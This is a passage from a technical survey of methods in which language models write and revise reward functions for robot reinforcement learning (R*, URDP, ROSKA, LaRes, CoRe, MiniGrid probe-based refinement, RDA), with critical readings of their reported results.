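R* gets its preferences from critics, which are also programs written by the language model. Each critic judges which of two segments is better, and Li and colleagues keep a label only if at least three of five critics agree on it. This rule can filter out doubtful pairs only if critics may also call a tie or abstain, because at least three of the five would always agree if each had to name a winner.

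Voting helps most when the critics make different mistakes. Suppose five critics each always name a winner and are right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right on 84% of pairs. Requiring four votes to agree would keep only 56% of the pairs but raise the accuracy of those labels to about 94%.

However, critics from the same language model are unlikely to be independent. If all five measure the distance between gripper and cube, and none checks whether the cube has left the table, they will all score hovering highly. The vote would then give the mistake a high-confidence label, and the fit would raise the weight on reaching.

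On eight simulated manipulation tasks, agents learned faster with R*'s rewards than with Eureka's and reached higher final success rates. This comparison does not separate the effect of refitting the weights from that of swapping modules. The critics also replace the success flag for only part of the search. Each reward structure in the population still needs a score, and evolutionary searches like Eureka get that score by training policies and measuring their success. Refitting can avoid training runs wasted on good components with bad weights, but it does not compare one structure with another.

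Refitting can also continue while the policy learns. *Learning Reward for Robot Skills Using Large Language Models via Self-Alignment* (2024) starts from reward programs that Text2Reward wrote without an example. At intervals during training, its system adjusts the parameters to bring the reward's ranking of behaviour closer to the language model's. In a peg-insertion task, for example, feedback from the policy's attempts led the language model to increase a parameter that encourages alignment with the hole. Policies trained with these updates ended up performing better than policies trained with fixed parameters.

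The paper compares the changing weights to a curriculum. A robot that cannot yet reach the peg needs a different emphasis from one that holds it slightly off-centre. The Gran Turismo filter's stored preferences concerned weaker drivers than the one being trained. Periodic refitting eases this problem because new comparisons can cover the policy's current behaviour. But the language model is still the evaluator, so a persistent error in its rankings will push the weights in the wrong direction at every update.

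### URDP: searching for weights with fewer trainings

R* sets reward weights without training a policy for each candidate set. Yang and colleagues' system, URDP, does train a policy with each set, judges the weights by that policy's success rate, and tries to find good weights in few attempts.

1. The language model (DeepSeek-V3 in the main experiments) writes a batch of reward programs.
2. URDP gives each component an uncertainty score based on how many programs in the batch contain something similar.
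3. It removes programs whose components duplicate those of another program.
4. For each remaining program, it searches for good weights, training one policy per attempt.
5. The language model receives the best program, its training statistics and the uncertainty scores, and revises the components.

The uncertainty score of a component is

$$U = 1 - \frac{n}{K}$$

where $K$ is the number of programs in the batch and $n$ is the number that contain a matching component. Two components match if their text or their meaning has a similarity of at least 0.95. In a batch of 16, a component that appears in 14 programs has an uncertainty of 0.125, and one that appears in a single program has an uncertainty of about 0.94.

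The score relies on self-consistency, the idea that an answer is more likely to be reliable if a language model gives nearly the same one each time. Yang and colleagues present the score as a way to identify ineffective components without simulation, but their algorithm uses it more cautiously. It drops duplicates, which would only repeat the same search for weights, and gives unusual programs more training runs. With a limit of ten runs per program, a program with an overall uncertainty of 0.3 gets three and one with 0.8 gets eight.

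Their own results give a reason not to drop the doubtful components. On a task where a robot hand turns an object, a penalty on the object's spinning speed had an uncertainty above 0.9, and removing it made the trained policies worse. Agreement within a batch measures how common an idea is in the language model's output, so a rare component may be a mistake or the best idea in the batch.

#### Choosing the next weights to try

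Bayesian optimisation is a method for finding the best input to a function that is expensive to measure. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untried set of weights, the model predicts a success rate and states how uncertain that prediction is. The next set to try is the one with the highest expected improvement over the best success rate so far, $y^*$:

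$$\text{EI}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\; f(w) - y^*)\big]$$

Suppose the best set so far succeeds in 60% of attempts. The model predicts 61% for set A, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and 55% for set B, with a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected improvement is about 1.1 points for A and 3.8 for B. The method tries B because it might turn out to be much better.

URDP changes this rule in two ways. It assumes that the success rate varies slowly with the weight of an uncertain component, and it discounts candidates that move such a weight far from its best value so far. A program with an unusual component therefore gets more attempts, but each attempt tends to change that component's weight only slightly. In Isaac Gym experiments, this version matched or beat ordinary Bayesian optimisation using 80% as many training runs. Asking the language model to choose the weights gave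 worse results than either method with the same number of runs.

#### The measured saving

Yang and colleagues tested 35 tasks in three collections. The table shows how many policies each method trained per task before it stopped improving, and how well the policies performed when both methods trained the same number. Isaac Gym scores are scaled so that the environment's sparse reward is 0 and the human-written reward is 1. The other scores are success rates.

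| Collection | Tasks | Eureka: trainings | URDP: trainings | Eureka: score | URDP: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Gym | 9 | 68.7 | 39.5 | 1.61 | 3.42 |
| Two-handed manipulation | 20 | 80.1 | 57.8 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| ManiSkill2 | 6 | 98.7 | 32.3 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The researchers report that URDP needs 52.4% as many training runs as Eureka. They add up the three averages to get this figure, which gives the six ManiSkill2 tasks as much weight as the twenty two-handed ones. Weighting every task equally gives about 61%. URDP still trains roughly 49 policies per task, compared with three or fewer for CARD, and it uses the true success rate after each one.

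Yang and colleagues print a prompt that includes a reward program for turning an object to a target orientation. Over ten checkpoints, the reward for spinning rose from 2.10 to 5.09, while the orientation reward stayed near 0.58 and success never exceeded 8%. The policy was learning to spin the object instead of pointing it the right way. A search over weights might help by reducing the weight on spinning.

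The orientation component has a different fault. It uses the first of the four numbers that encode the object's rotation relative to the target, and a comment in the code describes that number as the cosine of half the angle between them. In Isaac Gym, the cosine is the last of the four. The first is zero at the target but also at many orientations far from it, so the component gives its full reward for all of them. Changing the component's weight cannot fix this, so a search over weights would use training runs to tune a component that cannot distinguish the target from those other orientations.

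The feedback prompt also gives the language model two conflicting instructions. The first is to revise the components and leave the numbers to the optimiser, and the second is to rescale any component that is much larger than the others.

### ROSKA: starting from part of an old policy

A better search over rewards does not shorten each training run, because a policy that starts from random parameters has to learn to stand or grip even if the previous policy already could. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Language-instructed Skill Acquisition via Reward-Policy Co-Evolution*, argue that this demands too much of the reward, which has to guide the robot from its first random movements to skilled behaviour. In their system, ROSKA, each new reward only has to improve an existing policy.

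The simplest way to do this is a full warm start from the old policy, but it can fail when the two rewards favour different behaviour. Suppose a robot hand has learned to hold an object still, and the new function rewards turning it. A well-trained policy rarely departs from the actions it has learned, so it seldom turns the object and has little chance to learn that turning is rewarded. A random policy turns the object by accident more often.

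The network may also have become harder to change. After long training, some of its units can saturate, meaning their output barely responds to their input, so little of the training signal passes through them. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which continuing from a converged network took more training than starting again.

ROSKA therefore blends the two starting points:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{best}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

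where $\theta_{\text{best}}$ holds the parameters of the previous best policy, $\theta_{\text{random}}$ a fresh random set, and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. The blend ratio is not the share of skill that survives. A network's layers multiply each other's effects, so halving the parameters in every layer weakens the old behaviour by much more than half, even before the random part adds noise. The result is a policy that leans towards its old actions without being committed to them.

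The best ratio depends on the reward, so ROSKA searches for it each time. It tries six ratios from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, then six more chosen by Bayesian optimisation. Each trial trains a blended policy for 200 updates and measures the task score. ROSKA then trains the best blend for longer. GPT-4o writes the rewards six at a time, and ROSKA changes its starting policy only when one of them beats the previous best. Five batches of six rewards require 360 short trials, totalling 72,000 updates, in addition to the longer runs.

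These trials may favour high ratios. Huang and colleagues rely on the observation that the blends' scores usually separate early in training. But a blend that keeps most of the old policy starts with a higher score, and may still lead after 200 updates even if a more random blend would later overtake it.

#### What the blend adds

The experiments cover six robot tasks in Isaac Gym. On three of them, Huang and colleagues compare the ratio found by search with fixed ratios. Each task has its own scoring measure, so scores are comparable only within a column.

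| Share of the old policy kept | Ant | Humanoid | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same as Eureka) | 10.25 | 7.24 | 9.56 |
| Half | 11.00 | 8.13 | 15.90 |
| All | 11.06 | 6.24 | 21.58 |
| Chosen by the search | 12.07 | 9.10 | 24.34 |

For the humanoid, a full warm start did worse on average than no warm start. Its results varied much more, with a standard deviation of 3.76 compared with 0.64, as one would expect if some runs got stuck in the old policy's behavior and others did not. For the robot hand, by contrast, keeping the whole policy more than doubled the score. Most of the gain there came from inheriting the policy, and a smaller part came from choosing the ratio.

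ROSKA used only 11% fewer training samples than Eureka, because the short trials use up much of what the warm start saves. The saving is larger if the aim is to match Eureka instead of beating it. With 44% fewer samples, ROSKA scored 10.7 to Eureka's 10.2 on the Ant and 13.7 to 9.5 on the robot hand, and both scored 7.2 on the humanoid.

Some of the headline gains for ROSKA are too high. Huang and colleagues report improvements over Eureka of 184% on an upside-down version of the robot hand task and 84% on a task with a different hand. Both figures match the scores of a variant that searches the ratios uniformly and uses more than twice as many samples as ROSKA. ROSKA's own scores give gains of 161% and 59%.

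ROSKA's gains may come from better rewards or simply from longer training. By the final round, its policy has inherited skills from several earlier training runs, while each Eureka policy has had only one. Training a policy with the best Eureka reward for an equally long time, or training a new policy from scratch with ROSKA's final reward, would help separate the two explanations. The new policy might well perform poorly, because ROSKA selects rewards for what they add to an existing policy. ROSKA produces a trained policy, so it is less useful to someone who needs a reward program for other robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* later tested warm starts separately from the rest of the search.

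ROSKA also relies heavily on its evaluator. It uses the task's own score to pick the best blend in each set of short trials, pick the best reward in each round and determine when to stop asking for more rewards. If the evaluator were a vision-language model or a person, 360 short trials would require at least 360 judgements.

### LaRes: relabelling old experience

Every training run produces a policy and a record of what the robot did. *LaRes* describes a system that stores this experience in one replay buffer, a large memory of past transitions. The language model writes a population of reward functions, each reward function is used to train a policy, and all the policies share the buffer. When a reward function changes, the system relabels the old transitions by replacing each stored reward with the value the new function gives to the same state and action.

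Suppose a stored transition brings a gripper from 10 to 8 centimetres away from a drawer handle. A reward function that deducts the remaining distance in metres would correctly label this transition −0.08, and one that awards 10 points per metre of progress would correctly label the same transition 0.2.

#### Why PPO cannot do this

Most of the systems described so far train with PPO, an on-policy algorithm. It estimates how good an action was from what followed under the current policy, so it has to discard its data after a few updates. Relabelling corrects the rewards in old data, but the actions still come from a different policy.

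PPO compares the probability of each action under the policy being trained with its probability under the policy that collected it. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.1 and the current one chooses it with probability 0.6, the ratio is 6. PPO usually stops giving credit for a good action once this ratio passes 1.2, so the transition adds nothing to the policy update. The return PPO calculates for the action also includes the rewards from what the old policy did afterwards, which may differ greatly from what the current policy would do.

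An off-policy algorithm can learn from transitions that any policy collected. It keeps an estimate, $Q$, of the return from each action, and moves it towards a target calculated from a single transition:

$$Q_i(s,a) \;\rightarrow\; R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma\, Q_i\big(s', \pi_i(s')\big)$$

Here $R_i$ is one of the rewards in the population, $\pi_i$ is the policy that learns from it, and $s'$ is the state after the action. In the drawer example, suppose the estimated return from the new position is 0.5 for the policy rewarded for progress. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.2 + 0.495 = 0.695$. The calculation does not use the probability that the old policy gave to the action, and it takes the next action from the current policy rather than the recording. SAC (soft actor-critic), a common algorithm for simulated robot arms, works this way.

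Sharing multiplies the data available to each policy. If four policies each collect 250,000 steps, each can learn from all one million, with the steps relabelled using its own reward. A reward added halfway through the search starts with a full buffer.

#### Costs and limits of a shared buffer

Reusing relabelled data saves simulation time, but each policy still has to update its networks on that data. After the reward changes, its old estimates of $Q$ are wrong until enough updates have corrected them. Reuse would save the most time on slow simulators or real robots. It would save less on a fast simulator that runs on the same GPU as the learner, where collecting steps may take less time than updating the networks.

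Relabelling also requires the buffer to hold everything a future reward function might use. If the language model adds a penalty for contact force but the buffer stored only positions, the old transitions lack the data needed to calculate the new reward. Storing the full simulator state avoids this problem but takes more memory.

The buffer also lacks behaviour that no policy has tried. An off-policy learner has to estimate the value of such actions without data and may overestimate it. The policies have to keep acting in the environment because new attempts correct these estimates. Offline learners such as the one in PROF cannot make new attempts, so they have to be more conservative.

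LaRes judges each reward by how well its policy performs, so it still depends on the task's own score. Because the policies share a buffer, a mediocre reward may look good when its policy has learned from trajectories that a better reward produced. This is acceptable if the aim is one good policy, but it makes the score a less reliable guide to which reward program the language model should revise.

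### CoRe: choosing by preferences and learning the rest

*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) uses preferences both to choose among reward programs and to train an additional reward. In each of five rounds, GPT-4.1 mini writes four programs from a description of the task and its state variables, without seeing the environment's code. CoRe selects the program that agrees best with a stored set of preferences, so it doesn't train a separate policy to test each candidate. It trains policies with SAC.

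The preferences come from Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, which compares two short videos and either picks the better one or returns no preference. Measured against actual progress on the task, 51.5% of its labels were correct, 15.0% were wrong, and the other 33.5% were "no preference". When it did pick a video, it was right about 77% of the time, close to the figure for the automatic judge in Gran Turismo.

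CoRe's formula gives half a point for a pair with no preference, however the reward orders it. If all such pairs stayed in the data, a perfect reward would score about 0.68 and a random one 0.5. This range is narrow, but CoRe collects up to 500 labels on each Meta-World task. With 500 independent pairs, the standard error of a perfect reward's score would be under two percentage points. The Gran Turismo filter, by comparison, never had more than 30 preferences.

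The additional reward, which Ni and colleagues call the residual, is a neural network that scores images and is trained on the same preferences with a Bradley–Terry loss. The vision-language model also rates how important each frame is, and a second loss term encourages the network's rewards to follow those ratings. CoRe limits both the program's reward and the residual to between −0.5 and 0.5 before adding them, so neither can dominate the sum.

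These are average success rates over the seven Meta-World tasks in the experiments, with three training runs per task:

| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| Program only, before any selection by preference | 53.2% |
| Program only, after two rounds of selection | 72.8% |
| Program only, after four rounds | 83.4% |
| Residual only | 59.0% |
| CoRe (program and residual) | 99.0% |
| Eureka | 75.5% |
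| Reference reward | 99.3% |

The program-only rows are the most relevant to how much compute revision needs. After four rounds, programs selected without comparing trained policies did better than Eureka's, even with labels from a fallible judge. Adding the residual closed most of the remaining gap. On the button-pressing task, for example, the program alone reached 59.3%, the residual alone 8.7%, and the two together 100%.

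However, Eureka may have been at a disadvantage. Its whole search took 1.87 hours and considered 20 candidates, while one plain SAC run took 0.97 hours on average. Twenty full runs in sequence would have taken more than 19 hours, so the candidates must have been trained in parallel or for much less time. If the runs were short, the result shows only that using preferences works better than testing candidates with short training runs, not with full ones.

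By the same figures, CoRe was no faster than this version of Eureka. It took 2.15 hours and used about 2 million tokens, costing $0.37 per run, while Eureka used 30,000 tokens and cost $0.03. Labelling videos and training the residual replaced some of the work of testing candidates.

Preferences can also express requirements that a success flag leaves out. In the Meta-World hammering task, the robot can drive in the nail with the handle of the hammer. A search that selects rewards by task completion favours a large weight on the nail's position, and the resulting policy may strike with whichever part of the hammer is easiest. A judge that watches the video can prefer the proper grip. The residual adds such preferences to the reward, but a designer cannot read it as code or look up which component went wrong.

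Ni and colleagues also ran policies trained in simulation on real robot arms, without further training. Over 20 attempts per task, CoRe's policy opened a drawer 90% of the time, compared with 70% for Eureka's, turned a dial 70% of the time, compared with 45%, and hammered in a nail 80% of the time, compared with 0%. The researchers had rebuilt the simulated scenes to match the laboratory and put visual markers on the objects so that the robot could locate them.

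## MiniGrid: short probe runs and named failure modes

Faults in a reward program can appear early in training, long before the policy stops improving. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore use short probe runs and apply a few fixed rules to the results to identify a named fault, such as reward hacking, for the language model to fix. They compare the process to debugging.

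On some tasks, the revised rewards greatly increase the success rate. It is hard to tell whether the diagnosis is responsible, because the prompt that includes it also includes general advice on writing rewards, which is the same whatever the probe showed.

### Keys, doors and a rare reward

The main experiments use MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. In the DoorKey task, the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square. The Farama Foundation, which maintains MiniGrid, gives the reward for success as

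$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{maximum steps}}$$

A quick success earns almost 1, a success on the last step earns 0.1, and a failure earns nothing. An untrained agent is unlikely to reach the key, the door and the goal in the right order by chance, so it almost never receives any reward. KeyCorridor requires more exploration. According to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page, the agent must search for a key in another room before it can pick up an object behind a locked door.

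The language model writes a program that adds rewards to this sparse one. The program can read the agent's action, its view of the grid, its position, what it is carrying, and short messages about events such as picking up the key. It also has a memory that lasts for one attempt, so it can add a bonus once and then stop.

The prompt recommends one-off bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for reaching subgoals, which are small next to a reward of about 1 for finishing. An agent cannot collect these bonuses repeatedly, so Wang and colleagues regard them as rough approximations of potential-based shaping, though without its guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

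### The loop and its three rules

One search runs as follows.

1. The language model writes a reward program from a description of the task.
2. PPO trains a policy with it for 500 attempts. This is the probe run.
3. If the policy's success rate reaches 95%, the revisions stop.
4. Otherwise, three rules check the probe's success rate and mean reward. The language model receives its program, these numbers, any warnings from the rules and a fixed list of common failures, and writes a revision.
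5. After at most three rounds, PPO trains a new policy from random weights for 3,000 attempts with the final program.

Three probes take 1,500 attempts, so a whole search takes at most 4,500. Training three programs in full would take 9,000. The system discards the probes' policies, although Wang and colleagues suggest that a warm start from them could save more attempts.

Unlike the prompts in Eureka and CARD, this one contains no component values, only the number of attempts, the success rate and the mean reward. The rules make up for some of this by interpreting the numbers:

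| Warning | Mean reward per attempt | Success rate | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Above 0.5 | Below 20% | None |
| Shaping too weak | Below 0.1 | Below 10% | None |
| Plateau | Any | Between 10% and 70% | More than 1,000 attempts, and success has changed by less than 5 points |

The plateau rule cannot apply to a probe of 500 attempts, so only two rules work on MiniGrid, and both require a success rate below 20%. When a probe ends with a success rate between 20% and 95%, the language model has to revise the program without any warning about what is wrong with it. The same happens if the policy succeeds in 5% of attempts and earns an average reward of 0.3, which is too high for one rule and too low for the other.

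### How first drafts fail

Wang and colleagues sort the faults in generated reward programs into three types, which they call reward flooding, semantic or API misunderstanding, and weak shaping.

In reward flooding, small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for completing the task. One program for DoorKey on an 8×8 grid gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and succeeded in about 5% of attempts.

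An invented example shows why. Suppose an attempt can last 600 steps. An agent that circles throughout, moving forward on three-quarters of its steps, earns $450 \times 0.02 = 9$. An agent that solves the task in 40 steps, 30 of them forward, earns 0.94 for the success and 0.6 for walking, or 1.54 in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gap is smaller, but circling still earns more (about 1.5, against 1.1 for solving the task) and is much easier to learn.

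A ranking check might have passed this program, since stored trajectories need not include an agent that walks in circles. The probe exposes the fault because the policy learns to circle during the probe. The resulting high reward and low success meet the conditions of the reward-hacking rule.

The second type of fault is a misread interface. In MiniGrid, actions 0 and 1 turn the agent left and right, and action 2 moves it forward in the direction it is facing. The language model sometimes writes reward programs that treat these numbers as directions on the map. Other programs look up information that the environment does not supply, so the bonus that depends on it may never be added.

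More information in the interface can also lead the language model to write worse rewards. Wang and colleagues removed the event messages from KeyCorridor and ran the search with five seeds. Success averaged 86.8%, compared with 55.2% in a parallel run that kept the messages. They suggest that messages about irrelevant objects led the language model to write rewards that were too specific. On the 8×8 DoorKey task, removing the messages made almost no difference, because a program can detect that the agent has the key by checking what the agent is carrying.

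Weak shaping, where the added bonuses are too small to guide the agent, was rare. Wang and colleagues labelled 49 programs from all their environments that had gone through revision, and found 23 cases of flooding, 17 of misread interfaces and one of weak shaping. The other eight had mixed faults or none. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the same programs independently and agreed on 35. It found all 17 misread interfaces but missed eight cases of flooding.

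In MiniGrid, misread interfaces were the most common fault, but none of the three rules tests for them. If a program looks up a missing field and never adds its bonus, both reward and success will be low. The system will then warn that the shaping is too weak, which suggests increasing a bonus that the program never gives.

Even without a misread interface, a low mean reward can have more than one cause. An average bonus of 0.06 per attempt could come from a bonus of 0.06 that the agent collects every time, or from a bonus of 0.3 that it collects in a fifth of attempts. Raising the bonus might help in the first case, but in the second the agent may need guidance towards the subgoal more than a larger reward for reaching it.

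The fixed list of common failures, which does not depend on the probe, fills some of these gaps. It gives the language model the action numbers for turning and moving forward, an instruction not to add bonuses at every step, a warning that a bonus of 0.1 may be too small, and a recommendation to track the agent's position to measure progress.

### A repair without a warning

The paper describes one revision sequence for the 8×8 DoorKey task in detail. The first program gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step the agent carried the key before opening the door. It deducted 0.02 per step late in the attempt. The policy succeeded in 29% of the probe's attempts.

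The next program dropped the reward for holding the key, and its probe reached 67%. Another revision raised the door bonus to 0.3 and penalised standing still, and the probe reached 78%. Full training then produced a policy that succeeded 99% of the time.

Wang and colleagues present this as an example of diagnostic feedback in use, but all three success rates are above 20%, so neither working rule could have triggered a warning. The language model received only the code, the numbers and the fixed list. The first item on the list forbids per-step bonuses, which is enough to explain why the model removed the reward for holding the key.

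Some of the credited improvements also have no effect. The researchers say that the final program tracks the agent's progress through each room to guide exploration. The printed code records the furthest column the agent has reached, but adds nothing to the reward when that number increases. The actual changes from the first program to the last were the loss of the holding bonus, a slightly larger door bonus, and a different penalty, which deducts 0.05 for each step once the agent has stayed in one place for more than 60 steps.

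The last rise, from 78% to 99%, came with six times as much training, so it may not reflect a better reward. The first program might also have succeeded with full training. In a separate test, the researchers trained ten policies under the reward generated for the same seed, and their success rates had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. A spread this small is likely only if nearly all attempts succeeded or nearly all failed. If that reward was the printed first draft, which had already reached 29% after 500 attempts, it is much more likely that nearly all succeeded.

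### Results over ten seeds

Each seed in the main experiments had its own reward program and training run. The table shows the average success rate over the last 100 training attempts, as a percentage, with the standard deviation across ten seeds.

| Task | No added reward | First draft | Refined | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, 5×5 | 99.8 ± 0.4 | 85.3 ± 31.4 | 99.7 ± 0.5 | 99.9 ± 0.3 |
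| DoorKey, 8×8 | 2.3 ± 1.1 | 58.3 ± 47.3 | 97.6 ± 3.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 ± 5.3 | 31.2 ± 37.1 | 86.7 ± 28.5 | 29.2 ± 17.8 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 ± 23.7 | 64.3 ± 32.6 | 88.8 ± 16.7 | 63.6 ± 15.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 ± 0.3 | 15.8 ± 7.8 | 24.3 ± 10.3 | 18.9 ± 5.2 |
| ObstructedMaze | 0.5 ± 0.7 | 7.4 ± 5.0 | 6.6 ± 2.3 | 6.5 ± 3.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 ± 4.2 | 19.9 ± 6.5 | 23.3 ± 7.2 | 17.7 ± 2.9 |

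On two further tasks, every method stayed below 1%.

Refinement's gains over the first draft are clearest on the 8×8 DoorKey task and KeyCorridor, where they remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The standard deviation for DoorKey's first drafts is 47.3, close to the largest possible, so most of them either worked well or hardly worked at all. To find out how much the program mattered, Wang and colleagues trained policies with every combination of five reward programs and five training seeds. They attribute 96% of the variation in DoorKey's success rate to the choice of program. For KeyCorridor the estimate is only 50%, and its margin of error is too wide to conclude much from it.

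KeyCorridor's results, which averaged 86.7%, also varied widely between seeds. One seed reached 19% and another 50%, so the other eight must have averaged almost 100%. A designer who ran the search once would probably get an excellent policy but could also get a poor one. The hand-written reward was a weak baseline on this task, with a lower success rate than the average first draft.

Adding rewards did not always help. In LavaGap, where the agent must get past deadly lava, the average first draft did no better than the original sparse reward, though refinement raised success to 88.8%. The 5×5 DoorKey task was already easy, and some first drafts made it harder. Refinement only restored the success rate PPO reached without any added reward. In FourRooms, where the agent must find its way through several open rooms, every added reward lowered success, even after refinement. Wang and colleagues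 suspect that the bonuses interfered with exploration.

### More training or more attempts at the reward

Refinement uses 1,500 more attempts than one-shot generation, in which the language model writes a single program and PPO trains a policy with it. To see whether the extra training explained the gains, Wang and colleagues trained the other policies for 4,500 attempts as well:

| Condition | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
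|---|---|---|
| No added reward, 4,500 attempts | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| First draft, 3,000 attempts | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| First draft, 4,500 attempts | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Refined, 4,500 attempts including probes | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The extra training made no difference to the first drafts on DoorKey, but on KeyCorridor it raised their success rate by almost 24 points, which cut refinement's lead from about 56 points to 32. The researchers conclude that refinement's advantage persists strongly. However, their equal-budget statistical tests compare refinement only with policies that had no added reward, a much weaker baseline than first drafts with longer training.

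Counting attempts instead of steps does not seem to have favoured refinement on these two tasks. Failed attempts usually run until the time limit, so a policy that often fails gets more training steps from the same number of attempts.

Another way to use 1,500 attempts is to write three independent programs, run a 500-attempt probe with each, and fully train a policy with the best one. This best-of-three method uses the probes to select a program, not to diagnose failures. It reached 92.3% on 8×8 DoorKey, 60.1% on KeyCorridor and 24.3% on UnlockPickup, compared with 97.6%, 86.7% and 24.3% for refinement. None of the differences is statistically significant.

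A simple calculation predicts most of the benefit of selection. Treat each program as one that either works or fails, and take the average success rate of first drafts as the probability that it works. The probability that at least one of three works is

$$1 - (1 - 0.583)^3 \approx 0.93$$

for DoorKey, very close to the measured 92.3%. The same calculation gives 67% for KeyCorridor, somewhat above the measured 60.1%. Wang and colleagues note that independent drafts often share the same flaw, which would make a second and third draft less useful than the calculation assumes.

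A small population search, limited to four language model calls and the same number of training attempts as refinement, was also competitive. Refinement itself uses at most four calls, one for the first draft and three for revisions. On these tasks, comparing several programs may work about as well as repeatedly revising one.

### Bare numbers and a list of failures

Wang and colleagues removed parts of the revision prompt to separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of trying again. In the metrics-only version, they gave the language model the success rate and mean reward, told it that the results were suboptimal, and asked it to write an improved program. They left out the warnings and the list of common failures. A second version included the list but not the warnings specific to each run.

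| Feedback for revisions | DoorKey, 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 68.6 ± 38.9% | 11.5 ± 10.1% |
| Numbers and the fixed list | 87.6 ± 30.6% | 70.7 ± 42.9% |
| Numbers, the fixed list and warnings | 97.6 ± 3.0% | 86.7 ± 28.5% |

Revising the reward function from the numbers alone was not enough. On KeyCorridor, the resulting policies did no better than those trained without any added reward, and much worse than the average first draft. On UnlockPickup, success fell to 6.8%, compared with 15.8% for first drafts. Without further guidance, a rewrite can easily replace a part of the program that was working. Ma and colleagues saw a smaller loss when they reduced Eureka's feedback to the task score, perhaps because Eureka tests 16 revisions at a time and can discard the bad ones.

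**Most of the measured gain from the fuller prompt came from its fixed list of advice, which requires no diagnosis.** Adding the list raised DoorKey's success rate by 19 points, and adding the warnings raised it another 10. On KeyCorridor, the list added 59 points and the warnings another 16. By these averages, the list accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement over bare numbers on DoorKey and nearly four-fifths on KeyCorridor.

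The evidence is strongest for the list's effect on KeyCorridor, where the 95% confidence interval runs from 32 to 84 points. Its effect on DoorKey could be due to chance, as could the additional effect of the warnings on both tasks.

A single seed accounts for nearly all of the warnings' apparent benefit on DoorKey. With that seed, the version without warnings reached 1% success and the full version reached 100%. This 99-point difference adds 9.9 points to the gap between the ten-seed averages. Without that seed, the two versions average about 97.2% and 97.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the warnings may prevent failure in an occasional hard case, which is possible, but one seed isn't enough to establish it.

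The 16-point gain on KeyCorridor is also uncertain, because the full method did worse when the researchers repeated it. They ran it four more times as a baseline for other tests, with three to five seeds each, and got averages of 40%, 53%, 55% and 71%. Combined with the original ten seeds, these runs average about 67%, slightly below the 70.7% for the list without warnings. The original ten seeds are still the fairer comparison, since the two versions started from the same first drafts where possible. But the repeats show that an unchanged method can vary this much between runs. The 8×8 DoorKey result is more secure, since three of these repeats averaged 93%, 94% and 100% on that task.

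The list names faults that the researchers had already found in generated rewards, and one item is specific to MiniGrid's numbered actions. People therefore made the diagnosis once, beforehand, instead of diagnosing each program. For a new environment, someone might have to examine a few failed programs before writing a useful list.

### The same prompt on both sides

In the main results, refinement also benefits from a better prompt than one-shot generation. The prompt for the first draft already lists the actions and recommends small one-off bonuses, but it leaves out the list of common failures. A designer could add that list to the first prompt, so part of refinement's lead may come from advice the language model could have had from the start.

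Wang and colleagues therefore used the same full prompt on both sides of each comparison. They ran the comparisons with three language models: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 from Anthropic, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effect of refinement depended on the task and the model, and none of the six contrasts was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The correction is needed because, if refinement has no effect, six independent tests at the 5% level have a 26% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Wang and colleagues use for their main results, would require the smallest of the six p-values to be below about 0.008. Refinement's original lead over first drafts on the two key tasks remained significant after a correction of this kind, but that comparison used unmatched prompts.

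Success rates vary so much between seeds that the matched comparisons could miss even a large effect, so they do not prove that refinement is useless. With ten seeds per side and a standard deviation of 40 points, similar to several results above, the average success rates would have to differ by more than 50 points to remain significant after the correction. Diagnosis might well add 10 or 15 points on these tasks, but detecting a gain that small would take many more seeds.

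## RDA and REvolve: a vision-language model or a person as the evaluator

The MiniGrid probes give the language model a success rate and a mean reward. The success rate captures most of what matters in a grid world, because an agent that reaches the green square has done its job. But a robot can reach its goal in ways the designer would reject. In one task from HumanoidBench, a collection of simulated humanoid tasks, the robot has to push a box to a target and succeeds when the box is within 10 centimetres of the target. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, told the robot to walk up to the box, stand behind it and push it while keeping contact. A policy trained with a Eureka reward threw the box to the target instead, which still counted as a success.

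A success rate of 100% then suggests that nothing needs fixing. Eureka's component statistics would not show that the robot let go either, unless some component measured contact.

Lee and colleagues' system, RDA, uses a vision-language model to evaluate the robot's behavior, while REvolve and ICPL use people. These evaluators can notice faults that a success flag does not record, but all three systems still train a policy under every candidate reward.

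### One instruction through RDA

RDA uses GPT-5 to write the rewards and to judge the behaviour. One search runs as follows.

1. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks. For the box task it lists seven, including standing upright, getting behind the box, placing both hands on it and pushing it forward.
2. It writes a batch of reward programs with components that correspond to the subtasks. Each program also adds a large bonus when the success flag comes on.
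3. SAC trains one policy under each program, sometimes with a warm start from the best earlier policy.
4. RDA records three attempts by each policy. GPT-5 receives frames from each attempt, the reward program and the component values. It describes what the robot does and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. RDA averages the scores over subtasks and attempts, and keeps the program with the highest average.
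6. GPT-5 rewords one subtask if its wording allowed the wrong behaviour, then writes a new batch based on the best program and the diagnosis.

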